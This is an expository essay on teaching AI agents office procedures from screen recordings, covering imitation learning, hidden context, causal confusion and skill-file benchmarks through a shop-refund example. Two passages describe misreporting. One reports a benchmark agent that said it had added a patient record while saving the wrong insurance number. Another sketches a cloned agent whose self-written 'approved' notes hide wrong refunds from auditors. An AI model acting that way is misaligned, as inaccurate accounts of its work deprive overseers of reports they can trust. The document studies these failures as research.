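$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value to the person of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Researchers call a person who chooses according to this formula *Boltzmann-rational*. If clerks refund seven out of ten similar late returns and ask for the goods back in the other three, the formula implies that a refund is worth $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85 units, more to them than asking for the goods back.

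This assumption helps a lot mathematically. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, gives a way to resolve the ambiguity for problems of this type, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes two conventions that pick out a single reward function from those that remain. Some methods, such as *BiCQL-ML* (2025), assume both that the expert follows the formula and that the data can identify the reward.

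The objection is right that assumptions about error can restore a definite answer, but whether that answer is correct depends on whether people err in the assumed way. For example, if clerk A made all seven refunds and clerk B made all three requests for the goods, each clerk acted consistently, and the figure of 0.85 describes neither of them.

Steinhardt and Evans show how much an inferred goal can depend on assumptions about how a person makes decisions. They simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day, then had two programs infer how much she cared about it. One program treated her as rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring. The other allowed for her giving too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and never assigned a high probability to that conclusion. Both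 programs had the same data, but the second did better because its designers had already thought of procrastination.

The standard assumptions are probably wrong for most human work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) list the three most common models of how people's preferences lead to behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, and say the true relationship is much more complex than any of them. Their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways researchers try to correct the models. Some add known biases by hand, as in the procrastination example, and others try to learn the pattern of errors from data.

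Christiano doubts that ordinary learning from data can reveal people's goals from their behaviour. Engineers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but a model of the whole person can predict perfectly without identifying which of their decisions were mistakes. He also expects that describing how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as writing a complete model of their behaviour.

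*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity several standard models leave, and concludes that eliminating either problem is unrealistic "except possibly in very narrow domains". Christiano similarly thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple account of their errors is roughly right, but probably not for running a company.

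The exception covers a fair amount of office work, such as choosing from dropdown menus and giving refunds on day 12 with a receipt. It probably doesn't cover late returns, because an outsider can't easily tell which of the three clerks is making a mistake.

### What a language model already knows

People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because some are views about what counts as a reasonable goal or a sensible choice. A later post, *Normative assumptions*, gives the example of assuming that people who express regret mean it.

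This suggests a promising reply to the whole argument. A language model has trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise what they and others do. It may have learned many of the shared assumptions from that text, so it could rate the spiteful clerk as very unlikely without a programmer having to exclude her.

The evidence so far is thin but fairly encouraging. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes Tomcat, a system that prompts a language model with a few worked examples and has it reason about what an incomplete or ambiguous instruction was meant to achieve. Tomcat matched human participants on a test built for the purpose.

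Actions are harder to interpret without instructions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to judge which arrangement of toy blocks someone was working towards. It picked the right goal after a single move in one case, but in another it rated all the candidate goals as equally likely because the move fitted every one of them. That was sensible, and it would be just as sensible to rate clerk A's possible attitudes to complaints as equally likely after seeing a thousand ordinary refunds.

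The experimenters know the correct answer in these tests, but the shop may not have one for late returns. Shops probably dislike both complaints and losses, but general knowledge isn't enough to work out how large a loss this shop would accept to avoid a complaint. A language model could probably write a plausible justification for any of the three clerks, and a manager who read only that justification might find it convincing.

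An agent can also ask people what their goal is. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a robot that helps someone cook. The system combines what the person says with what they do, and asks a question only when the answer should be worth the interruption. For example, if someone puts pasta in the pot, the robot may ask whether they want red or white sauce. The system made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with.

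A company could question its clerks in much the same way, and a few questions about expired cards might be as informative as months of recordings. The answers would need some checking. *Normative assumptions* points out that people sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy left out a good deal even when they tried to be thorough.

### Copying without knowing why

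Behaviour cloning seems to avoid the difficulty because it doesn't require a theory of what clerk A wants. This is a strong argument for using it if a company is happy with its clerks' decisions and expects the same kinds of case to keep arriving.

Christiano says that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to "human mimicry and no farther", so the company cannot expect such a model to outperform its clerks. To do better, an agent needs an account of which of the clerks' actions were mistakes, so that it can discard those and keep the rest. Christiano calls this account "the main affair".

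Even plain copying can require knowing the goal once conditions change. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A program that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, but it will wrongly predict that they ignore a shortcut if one appears. Office recordings contain many such tasks. A clerk who spends all day copying order numbers from one program into another would stop once someone linked the programs, but an agent trained on the recordings might well keep copying.

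The expired card creates the same difficulty at the returns desk. If the recordings contain only ordinary late returns, a clone of clerk A may fill in the form or refuse the customer with the kettle and the expired card, depending on chance details of its training. The shop can't tell from the clone's perfect record on ordinary refunds which of the two clerk A would have done.

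## What a recording leaves out, and the errors that follow

Suppose the shop only wants an agent that copies clerk C. It doesn't need to know her goals, and it has no complaints about her work or the supervisor she phones. An agent trained on her recordings can still do badly, for reasons that recording a better clerk wouldn't fix.

### The supervisor's missing answer

Clerk C phones the supervisor about every late return and refunds the customer only if the supervisor says yes. Over 100 calls, the supervisor says yes 60 times. The supervisor's unrecorded answers are *hidden context*, information that the demonstrator used and the recording lacks. All 100 traces look alike until the call ends, but 60 then show a refund and 40 show a refusal, so clerk C seems to contradict herself.

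A clone trained on these traces learns the 60% and refunds that share of late returns at random. The clone and clerk C agree when both refund or both refuse, which happens with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

In 24 of every 100 cases, the clone pays a refund that the supervisor would have refused, and in another 24 it refuses one she would have approved. A manager who looks only at the monthly total would miss these errors, because the clone pays as many refunds as clerk C does. Recording another 10,000 calls the same way would make the estimate of the 60% more precise, but the clone would still agree with the supervisor in 52% of cases.

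*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a highway example of the same problem. A drone films cars from above, and a program learns from the footage when to speed up. The drivers also react to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone can't film. In a toy version with made-up probabilities, the drivers make the right choice every time, while a perfect copy of their recorded behaviour makes the right choice half the time.

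The paper also works out when imitation is possible despite hidden causes. Its test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose the supervisor decides by looking up what the customer has returned before:

> past returns → supervisor's answer → refund or refusal → result for the shop
>
> past returns → result for the shop

The test is to erase the arrow that leaves the clerk's action and look for any other route between the action and the result, following arrows forwards or backwards. Here, one route runs back from the refund to the supervisor's answer, back again to the past returns, and then forward to the result. The last step is there because a customer who has returned worn goods before is more likely to cost the shop money. The diagram guarantees that an agent can match the clerk's results only if the agent can observe something that blocks every such route.

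The supervisor's answer blocks this route, so an agent that gets the answer can do as well as clerk C without ever learning about past returns. If the supervisor answered by tossing a coin instead, there would be no route to block, and the clone would serve the shop as well as clerk C does, even though it would still agree with her only 52% of the time.

Drawing the diagram's arrows correctly takes knowledge of the job that isn't in the recordings. The test is also slightly too strict, since Zhang and colleagues show that the numbers in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone doesn't.

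The most useful addition to the recordings of clerk C's cases is therefore the supervisor's missing reply. The shop could transcribe the calls or, more cheaply, ask the supervisor to reply by chat. The agent would need those replies at work as well as in training, since an agent that learned from the supervisor's answers but can't contact her would have to guess. If clerk C gave a reason aloud, such as "she says he's a regular", the agent might be able to decide some cases without the supervisor, as long as it can look up who the regulars are.

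Some hidden causes are invisible to the demonstrator too. A slow network might make a clerk click twice and also change what appears on the next screen. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates such noise from things the expert knows and uses earlier parts of each recording to correct for it. The method beat earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks, which are very different from clerical work such as processing returns.

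### What a longer history adds

An agent can sometimes infer hidden context as it works. For example, a supervisor might decide each morning whether to allow late returns that day, and the accounts department might reverse any refund that goes against her decision. An agent that pays two refunds for late returns and sees both reversed could work out that late returns aren't allowed that day.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden context of this kind, which stays fixed for a whole episode and leaves signs in what the learner observes. In the paper's simplest experiment, an expert knows which of five levers is the right one, but the learner doesn't. After each pull, the learner gets positive or negative feedback that is sometimes wrong, and it can use the full history of pulls and feedback.

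A learner that treated its past actions as its own choices matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Another learner treated every action in the history as the expert's. At some noise levels, it picked a lever at random and pulled it forever, and after 2,000 pulls it was right only one time in five. A small change in the noise could switch it between success and failure.

Two further experiments used simulated running tasks in which the expert knew the target speed but the learner had only indirect or delayed information about it. Giving a behaviour-cloned model a history of the last five steps made it perform worse. The same history did little harm to a model trained with *DAgger*, a method in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts.

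Clerk C's phone calls don't fit this pattern, because each answer concerns one customer and leaves no sign until she acts on it. A longer history therefore doesn't help the agent with the calls. It could help a lot with the morning decision, but only if training prepares the agent to read a history it partly wrote.

### Learning from the wrong cue

Even when a recording contains everything the demonstrator used, extra information can make the trained model worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models that learn to drive from video, one with the full view and one with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first model has learned to brake when the light is on. Treating something that merely accompanies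 an action as its cause is called *causal confusion*.

Clerk A's recordings could easily contain a signal like that light. Suppose clerk A decides to give a refund, sets the case status to "refund in progress", and then opens the payment form. The status comes before nearly every payment, so a model can predict payments from it and ignore the price of the item. The model would do very well on *held-out cases*, which are kept out of training and used only for testing, because clerk A set the status in those too. At work the agent sets the status itself, so if it selects "refund in progress" by mistake, it could go on to make a payment.

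A model is especially likely to rely on the demonstrator's previous action as a cue. For example, a clerk paging through a long order history might press "next" fifteen times in a row. A model that predicts another press after each one is right fourteen times out of fifteen, but when it does the task itself, it never stops pressing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem" and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

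De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to what a model could observe in several simulated control tasks and video games. These models needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without the previous action, or never matched them. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

In a driving experiment in a realistic video game, Wang and colleagues compared models with and without a record of where the car had been.

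| | Prediction error (perplexity) on held-out driving | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spreads are wide, but the model that did worse on the held-out data drove better on every measure. A company that chooses between two agents by how well they predict its clerks' actions could therefore pick the one that does the job worse.

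The agent needs cases where the status and the decision don't match. A thousand more ordinary refunds won't help much, since the two match in all of them. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then asked an expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions varied most across subsets. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. The shop could show clerk A a late return for a $70 coat with the status already at "refund in progress" and ask what should happen next.

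A clerk's spoken reason might reveal the cue more easily. If clerk A says "under fifty, so I'll refund it", the cue is obviously the price. But none of these experiments tested spoken reasons, and clerks may leave out cues, as the surgeons did.

*Fighting Copycat Agents* proposes a remedy that needs only the existing recordings. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such remedies can have strong guarantees, because their own proofs require the agent to interact with the environment.

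Current agents can still be misled by their history after a mistake. *MOON* (2026) tested four models that follow written directions through simulated buildings, using what they have seen so far as history. When a model had strayed from the route, erasing its history raised its chance of reaching the goal from 13.7% to 28.6%. Erasing it while the model was still on the route lowered the chance from 76.0% to 48.3%.

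After straying, the models' main error was to keep going. Right after a step forward, they continued without turning in 48% of cases, compared with 2% for an expert in the same position. Replacing their history with one from a different building barely changed their success after straying, so the harm came more from the history's length than from its content. The paper's fix adds a small model that judges when to erase the history and a second model that takes over afterwards. This raised success by 5 to 6 points, while erasing at random moments did worse than not intervening.

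### Reading its own note as evidence

The learner that pulled one lever forever made a mistake that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. When the model sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

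Now the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. Every box opened in the recordings had a prize in it, so the model predicts with certainty that box 1 has one, when the true chance is one half.

At the returns desk, suppose clerk C types "approved" in the case notes whenever the supervisor says yes and never otherwise. If *she* wrote the note, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the supervisor said yes as

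$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{note}) = \frac{1 \times 0.6}{1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.4} = 1$$

The clone has no answer from the supervisor. It types "approved" in a random 60% of cases, because that is how often the word follows a call. The note is then equally likely whether the supervisor would have said yes or no:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{note}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

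So the note carries no information. But the agent still pays the refund, because the note is in its context and in the recordings a refund always followed the word "approved". It makes the same 24 wrong refunds per 100 cases as before, but each one now has an approval on file, so an auditor who checks payments against notes would not catch them.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. Because the agent caused these actions, they aren't evidence of what was true beforehand. The agent can still learn from what happens next, such as the accounts department reversing the payment. Drawing these inferences correctly requires knowledge of what causes what, which a model trained only to continue recordings doesn't reliably have.

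They also show that training can produce this behaviour if the model learns to predict what the expert would have done at each point, rather than what the model itself did next. For example, if the agent had typed "approved" without a call, Clerk C would correct that to "phone the supervisor".

Extra recordings of clerk C alone don't help, because all her notes are true. Labelling each note with its author isn't enough either, because the demonstrations contain no notes written by an agent, so the model can't learn from them to distrust such notes. It is safer to rely on a saved message from the supervisor. The payment program could then block a late refund until it finds that message, regardless of what is in the notes.

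Self-delusion does little harm when the screen shows what the demonstrator knew. For example, an agent that can see the receipt and the purchase date does not need to rely on its own note about them.

### How small errors add up

Even with no hidden context and no misleading cues, a clone makes occasional slips. If it has a 1% chance of a first slip at each step, its chance of completing 40 steps without one is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. The recordings in *Work2Skill* typically had more than thirty actions, so 40 steps is an ordinary length for an office task.

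The harm a mistake does depends on what the agent does next. Suppose it opens the order of another customer with the same surname. If the clerks never made this mistake in the recordings, the agent has no example of how to recover, and its next actions may be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that such errors can compound, with the total growing with the square of the task's length.

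The argument is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a slip at each step and $T$ the number of steps. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, everything from there to the end is wrong, which makes $T - t + 1$ mistakes. Adding up over all steps gives

$$\text{expected mistakes} \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\leq\; \varepsilon T^2$$

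If the agent recovers immediately after every slip, it makes only about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes. With a 1% chance of a slip, the two cases compare as follows.

| Steps | Clean runs | Mistakes if the agent recovers at once | Mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 67% | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 160 | 20% | 1.6 | 80.8 |

The 67% figure is based on the assumption that the risk of error is the same at every step of every case, which is unlikely. If one case in ten is hard, and the agent makes errors on 10% of the steps in those cases and none in the others, the average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of runs have no errors. At the returns desk, the hard cases would mostly be the late returns.

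*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related objection about text, arguing that a language model's errors don't accumulate evenly from word to word. It points to evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence. In one measurement it cites, only about 9% of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes, depended strongly on distant context.

Other evidence suggests that one error can lead to more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models are more likely to make errors when the history they are given contains their own earlier errors. Prompting the models to check their work didn't fully fix this. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably, but the test task didn't depend on anything earlier. A refund agent limited to recent turns could lose a receipt date it still needs.

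### Corrections where the agent goes wrong

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to deal with compounding errors. It first trains a model by ordinary behaviour cloning. The model then attempts the task, and an expert gives the action she would have taken in each situation it reached. Her answers are added to the original demonstrations, a new model is trained on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the steps herself, so that she doesn't waste time on situations that only a poor first model would reach.

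If the agent is stuck in the wrong customer's order, clerk A might tell it to go back and search by order number. Recordings of runs without mistakes don't contain that instruction, however many there are. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier approaches in both.

DAgger can make mistakes grow in proportion to the task's length rather than its square, but only if the expert could easily recover from a slip. The extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the length of the task, $\varepsilon$ is now the chance of a slip in the situations the agent itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the agent opens the wrong page, $u$ is a couple of clicks, but if it pays a refund to a fraudster, $u$ is the price of the goods. Corrections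 don't supply hidden context either, because clerk C can't tell from a screenshot whether to refund a kettle without phoning the supervisor.

Experts also find it hard to give useful corrections when control constantly switches between them and the learner, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over. Methods of this kind tend to do well in experiments, but a long stretch of expert control can lead to situations the learner would not have reached by itself.

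### Whether long tasks need corrections

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth does not imply that plain behaviour cloning is a poor choice for long tasks, although researchers had read it that way for years. The 2010 bound takes the error per step as given and assumes the worst case for what follows. The 2024 paper instead bounds the chance that the clone's actions differ from the expert's at any point in a run.

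This chance is the same whether the expert acts and the clone predicts or the other way round, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. So if the clone rarely departs from complete recordings of the expert, it will rarely depart from what the expert would do when it acts alone. With $n$ recordings, the expected loss compared with the expert is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

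$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole run can be worth and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could have learned. The length of the task doesn't appear. If each step can earn or lose something, $R$ grows with the length, and the loss grows in proportion to it rather than with its square. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss didn't grow with length. The results for text generation were less clear-cut.

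The result depends on three conditions. Training must use the log-probability objective, as standard behaviour cloning does. The model must use the same weights at every step, as language models do, because otherwise $|\Pi|$ grows with the length. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. Clerk A might meet this last condition, but the three clerks together don't. If the expert varies, halving the error can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

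The most important condition is that the model can represent the expert's policy using what it observes. No model can do that for clerk C without the supervisor's answers, so the result does not apply there. When the conditions hold, more recordings of the same kind help, and no method based on corrections can improve on the guarantee in general. Foster and colleagues still expect corrections to help in practice, where the conditions often fail.

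Recent work on language-model agents supports that expectation. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a teacher and a student took turns within the same software-engineering tasks, so the student learned from situations it had helped create. For small student models with 4 and 8 billion weights, this training beat training on the teacher's demonstrations alone, and it also beat two popular methods that learn from the student's own attempts.

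*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that the original DAgger suits such agents badly because it requires judging every step, although many steps can't be judged until later, and because it assumes the teacher is always right. The paper's method finds the first error in the student's attempt, corrects it and lets the student continue from there. It also filters out the teacher's mistakes.

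Correcting only the first error would also suit an office, because clerks would be willing to label far fewer screens than a teacher model can. Bosworth's plan at Meta, in which agents do the work and staff step in where they feel the need, would produce roughly this kind of correction, while recordings of staff working alone would not.

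## Turning recordings into explicit steps and decision rules

A manager can read and edit a skill file, but nobody can read the weights that a clerk's corrections change in a cloned agent. To write a skill file from recordings, someone has to work out which steps matter and what decided each case. Researchers were trying to get such rules from experts long before language models existed.

### Interviewing experts and watching them

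In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built *expert systems*, programs that applied hand-written if-then rules to problems that normally needed a specialist. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built to help doctors choose antibiotics, had several hundred rules. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists, which was slow. Edward Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) described this as the bottleneck, and the problem is still known as the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*.

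Randall Davis, also at Stanford, tried to get around this problem with TEIRESIAS, a program that let a doctor who disagreed with one of MYCIN's conclusions trace it back through the rules, then correct a rule or add a missing one. Experts who can't list their own rules, like the surgeons who left out so many decisions, may still notice at once that a particular answer is wrong.

In *programming by demonstration*, the user performs a task and software writes a program to do it. Allen Cypher's Eager, from 1991, detected repeated actions on an Apple computer and offered to complete the rest. The hard part is inferring what the user intended. Someone who copies the third line of an email into a form may want the third line every time, or may want the order number, which happened to be on the third line.

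Web pages keep changing, and Li and colleagues recount that early browser tools such as CoScripter broke when an interface changed. A language model can recognise an order number wherever it appears and find a button that has moved. Their system, ALLOY, uses a language model to turn a browser demonstration into a diagram of subtasks that the user can edit. Twelve people tried it and preferred it to written prompts for the harder tasks. However, ALLOY treats each workflow as a single linear example, without conditions, loops or error recovery.

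### Building a task model from clicks

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called Task Model Induction. The method uses screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, with no description of what the person was doing. For each task it finds, it produces a *task model* that combines the goals the person seems to have pursued with the order of the steps and how they repeat.

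Suppose the method has a recording of clerk A's morning. The position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the clerk did, so the method gives a language model that can also read images the screenshots from just before and just after the click. The model writes down what clerk A did, in which application and to which record, for example "opened the order for the kettle". It is instructed to describe only what is visible and not to guess at motives.

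A language model then groups these events into actions that each change something, such as filling in the refund amount. It works backwards from the end of the recording because only later events confirm that a change was complete. Next, it groups the actions into *activities*, each with one small objective, such as checking the purchase date. This time it works forwards, because it can tell when a new objective starts by comparing each action with the ones before.

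Clerk A probably switched to other things while handling the kettle, perhaps to read a message about stock or check the football results. The method therefore goes through the activities one by one, adding each to an existing task or starting a new one. For each task it keeps a short summary and a list of identifiers, such as names, files and order numbers. The kettle's order number appears in both the customer's email and the payment program, so the method groups the activities in the two programs into the same task. A final pass merges tasks that have the same objective.

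For each task, the method builds two structures separately. One is a tree of goals, with the whole task at the top and the observed activities at the bottom. The other describes the control flow: which activities follow one another and which repeat. A pattern counts as a loop over items only if it occurs at least twice with little changed except the item. Repeated activities count as a conditional loop only if they continue until a condition holds, such as the form accepting an address.

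The two structures often divide the work differently. If clerk A handled three late returns in a row, the goal tree might contain three separate goals, while the control flow contains one loop. The method then keeps the loop and fits the goals inside it:

> Deal with the late returns
> For each request: open the order, check the receipt, check the date, pay the refund

The goals in the tree are a language model's interpretation of what clerk A did. Many goals fit the same actions, and this method can't determine which ones clerk A had in mind. Someone can check only whether a goal groups the activities sensibly.

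### Why the branches are missing

The program above contains no "if". Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1966 that programmers can build any procedure from sequence (doing one thing after another), iteration (repeating) and selection (choosing between paths according to a condition). Jiang and colleagues deliberately leave out selection, because a trace contains the path the person took and usually no sign of the paths they rejected.

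This is a serious omission for the returns desk, because the decision about a late return is a selection. If every late return that morning was for a cheap item, the recording would support a loop that refunds every late return, and an agent following it would also refund a $300 coat returned late.

The argument is strongest for a single recording. With many recordings, an analyst can compare cases that ended differently and begin to infer the rejected paths. Suppose clerk A refunded late returns worth $12, $25 and $40 and refused ones worth $65 and $90. The price limit could be anywhere from $40 to $65. But if the three customers who got refunds were the only regulars, a rule about regulars would fit the five cases just as well. More cases would help distinguish the two rules, provided the recordings show which customers are regulars.

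### How accurate the recovered steps are

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 38 recorded sessions of people doing computer work such as data analysis, writing and design. The sessions lasted 68 minutes on average and contained about 1,300 events each.

Each session recorded one assigned task, so the researchers tested how well the method separated tasks by cutting sessions into pieces and shuffling together pieces from 2 to 15 sessions. The method scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is what chance would give. That is very good, but every piece had at least ten activities from one task. Shorter switches, such as a clerk glancing at another customer's order for five seconds, are harder to separate.

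To test the recovered steps, the researchers had two language models judge whether the descriptions in each part of the task model matched what had happened. They compared the full method with an existing tool that summarises a session phase by phase and with a single prompt that asks for the whole task model at once. They also tried a version that built the goals and the control flow together.

| | Accurate steps, GPT-5.5 as judge | Accurate steps, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
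|---|---|---|
| Phase-by-phase summary | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Single prompt | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Goals and control flow built together | 56.0% | 87.3% |
| Full method | 74.9% | 87.8% |

The full method scored well above the summary tool with both judges, by 45 points with one and 19 with the other. The leads differ mostly because the two judges gave the summary tool such different scores. Building the two structures separately made almost no difference to step accuracy with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge. Three further runs of the method averaged 69.1% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 90.1% with Claude Sonnet 5.

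Two people also scored 20 of the sessions. They agreed on 85% of the yes-or-no questions, and both models' scores on those questions fell within the range of the two people's scores. So the models seem usable as judges, and probably between a tenth and a third of the steps were wrong.

The errors were more common where the work was messy. People corrected mistakes in 89% of the sessions and searched around for something in 87%. With GPT-5.5 as judge, about 67% of the step descriptions in those stretches were accurate, compared with about 80% in clean ones. The method was also worse at identifying where one part of the work ended and the next began in the messy stretches.

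Early errors could also spread down the tree. When a goal high in the tree covered the wrong activities, 83% of the goals below it were faulty, compared with 24% when the higher goal was sound.

An accurate description is useful to an agent only if it helps with new cases. The researchers took one successful demonstration from each of 20 families of similar tasks, had GPT-5-mini write a skill file from it, and gave the file to the same small model to use on other tasks in the same family.

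| What the agent had to read | Held-out tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No skill file | 8.57% |
| Skill file written by human experts | 10.00% |
| Skill file from the raw recording or a summary of it, whichever did better | 14.29% |
| Skill file from the task model | 18.57% |

Jiang and colleagues describe the last step as a 30% improvement. That is correct as a ratio, but the absolute gain was about four percentage points, and the agent still failed more than four times out of five. All four percentages are consistent with 6, 7, 10 and 13 successes in 70 attempts. If there were 70 attempts, the task model's lead was only three successes. The results may also reflect the limits of a small model more than the usefulness of task models, since a stronger agent might have used the same files better.

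### Recordings against experts' instructions

The experts' skill files helped surprisingly little. They covered over 93% of what the benchmark's scoring guide required, far more than files drawn from recordings, yet the agent completed only slightly more tasks with them than with no skill file. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when comparing the two kinds of instructions on 28 Windows tasks, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records.

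In one condition, experts wrote step-by-step instructions for each task. In the other, a language model wrote the steps from one screen recording of an expert doing the task without mistakes, and nobody edited them. Both conditions used the same definition of the finished task and the same automatic checks. The checks covered changes that should not have happened as well as those that should, so they could distinguish harmless failures from those in which the agent made unwanted changes.

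| Agent | Completed correctly, expert's steps | Completed correctly, steps from recording | Left something wrong, expert's steps | Left something wrong, steps from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
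| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four agents that could do a fair number of the tasks all did much worse when given the steps from recordings. The extra failures were mostly harmless, and the share of runs that left something wrong stayed the same. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so small differences mean little, but the gap for Opus is 8 tasks out of 28.

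Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The experts in *LegacyWorld* wrote instructions for the exact task, while the expert-written skill files covered whole families of tasks. The *LegacyWorld* recordings also captured less. They highlighted clicks but didn't log keystrokes, so a keyboard shortcut could easily go unnoticed.

*Work2Skill* offers some evidence that such details matter. Removing the keystroke logs, the still images or the descriptions of what people clicked lowered the agent's score by 5 to 11 points out of 100. In that system, the agent that writes the skill file can go back to any part of the recording when a step is unclear. It also has instructions to replace particular inputs with general descriptions and to keep any checks that show when a step is finished. It doesn't try the skill out, so the file is untested when another agent first uses it.

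The resulting skill files still helped when the researchers changed the details of a task, such as a flight's destination and date. Mean scores on the changed tasks were 3.9 to 8.6 points higher with the original skill file than without one. These gains are better evidence of learning a procedure than success on the demonstrated task would be.

But screening the 350 demonstrations for success excluded most of what makes ordinary work hard to learn from, such as abandoned attempts and refunds that somebody later regretted. Jiang and colleagues also used a successful demonstration for each skill file.

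Some researchers add by hand what the recording lacks. In *LegacyWorld*, people wrote the definition of success, which mattered when one agent reported that it had added a patient. The record was complete and plausible, but the agent had saved the wrong insurance number. In *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) let experts add rules that no recording shows, such as which values to check after a change. Three models each completed all five tasks in a solar plant design program with the resulting instructions, compared with one to three tasks without them. The researchers counted the best of three attempts.

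Finished work can also be evidence of the steps that produced it. *Replication as Learning* describes an agent that takes a validated spreadsheet and reconstructs how someone must have produced it from the company's data. Across 120 simulated companies, the agent did better than methods based on looking up documents. This approach suits a spreadsheet better than a refund because the agent can compare its reconstructed figures with the real ones.

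### Learning the rules of an audit

Most of these studies concern tasks with a known correct result. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to recover the rules behind a judgement. They studied a large Chinese delivery company, where auditors review appeals in disputes over who is liable for a damaged parcel. An auditor looks up the shipment in several systems, approves or rejects the appeal, and assigns it to a category.

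The researchers recorded two expert auditors, with their consent, and used shipment numbers to split the recordings into cases, which gave 555 traces. A language model that reads images turned 476 of them into structured records, each listing the systems the auditor consulted, the facts they looked at and the decision. Another language model read a sample of the records and wrote a first draft of the rules.

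The first draft of the rules did not help. On 111 cases, five language models matched the auditors' decisions an average of 69.2% of the time with the rules and 70.3% without them. Giving the models a few worked examples instead raised the average to 73.3%. The draft apparently contained the obvious rules, which a capable model could work out for itself.

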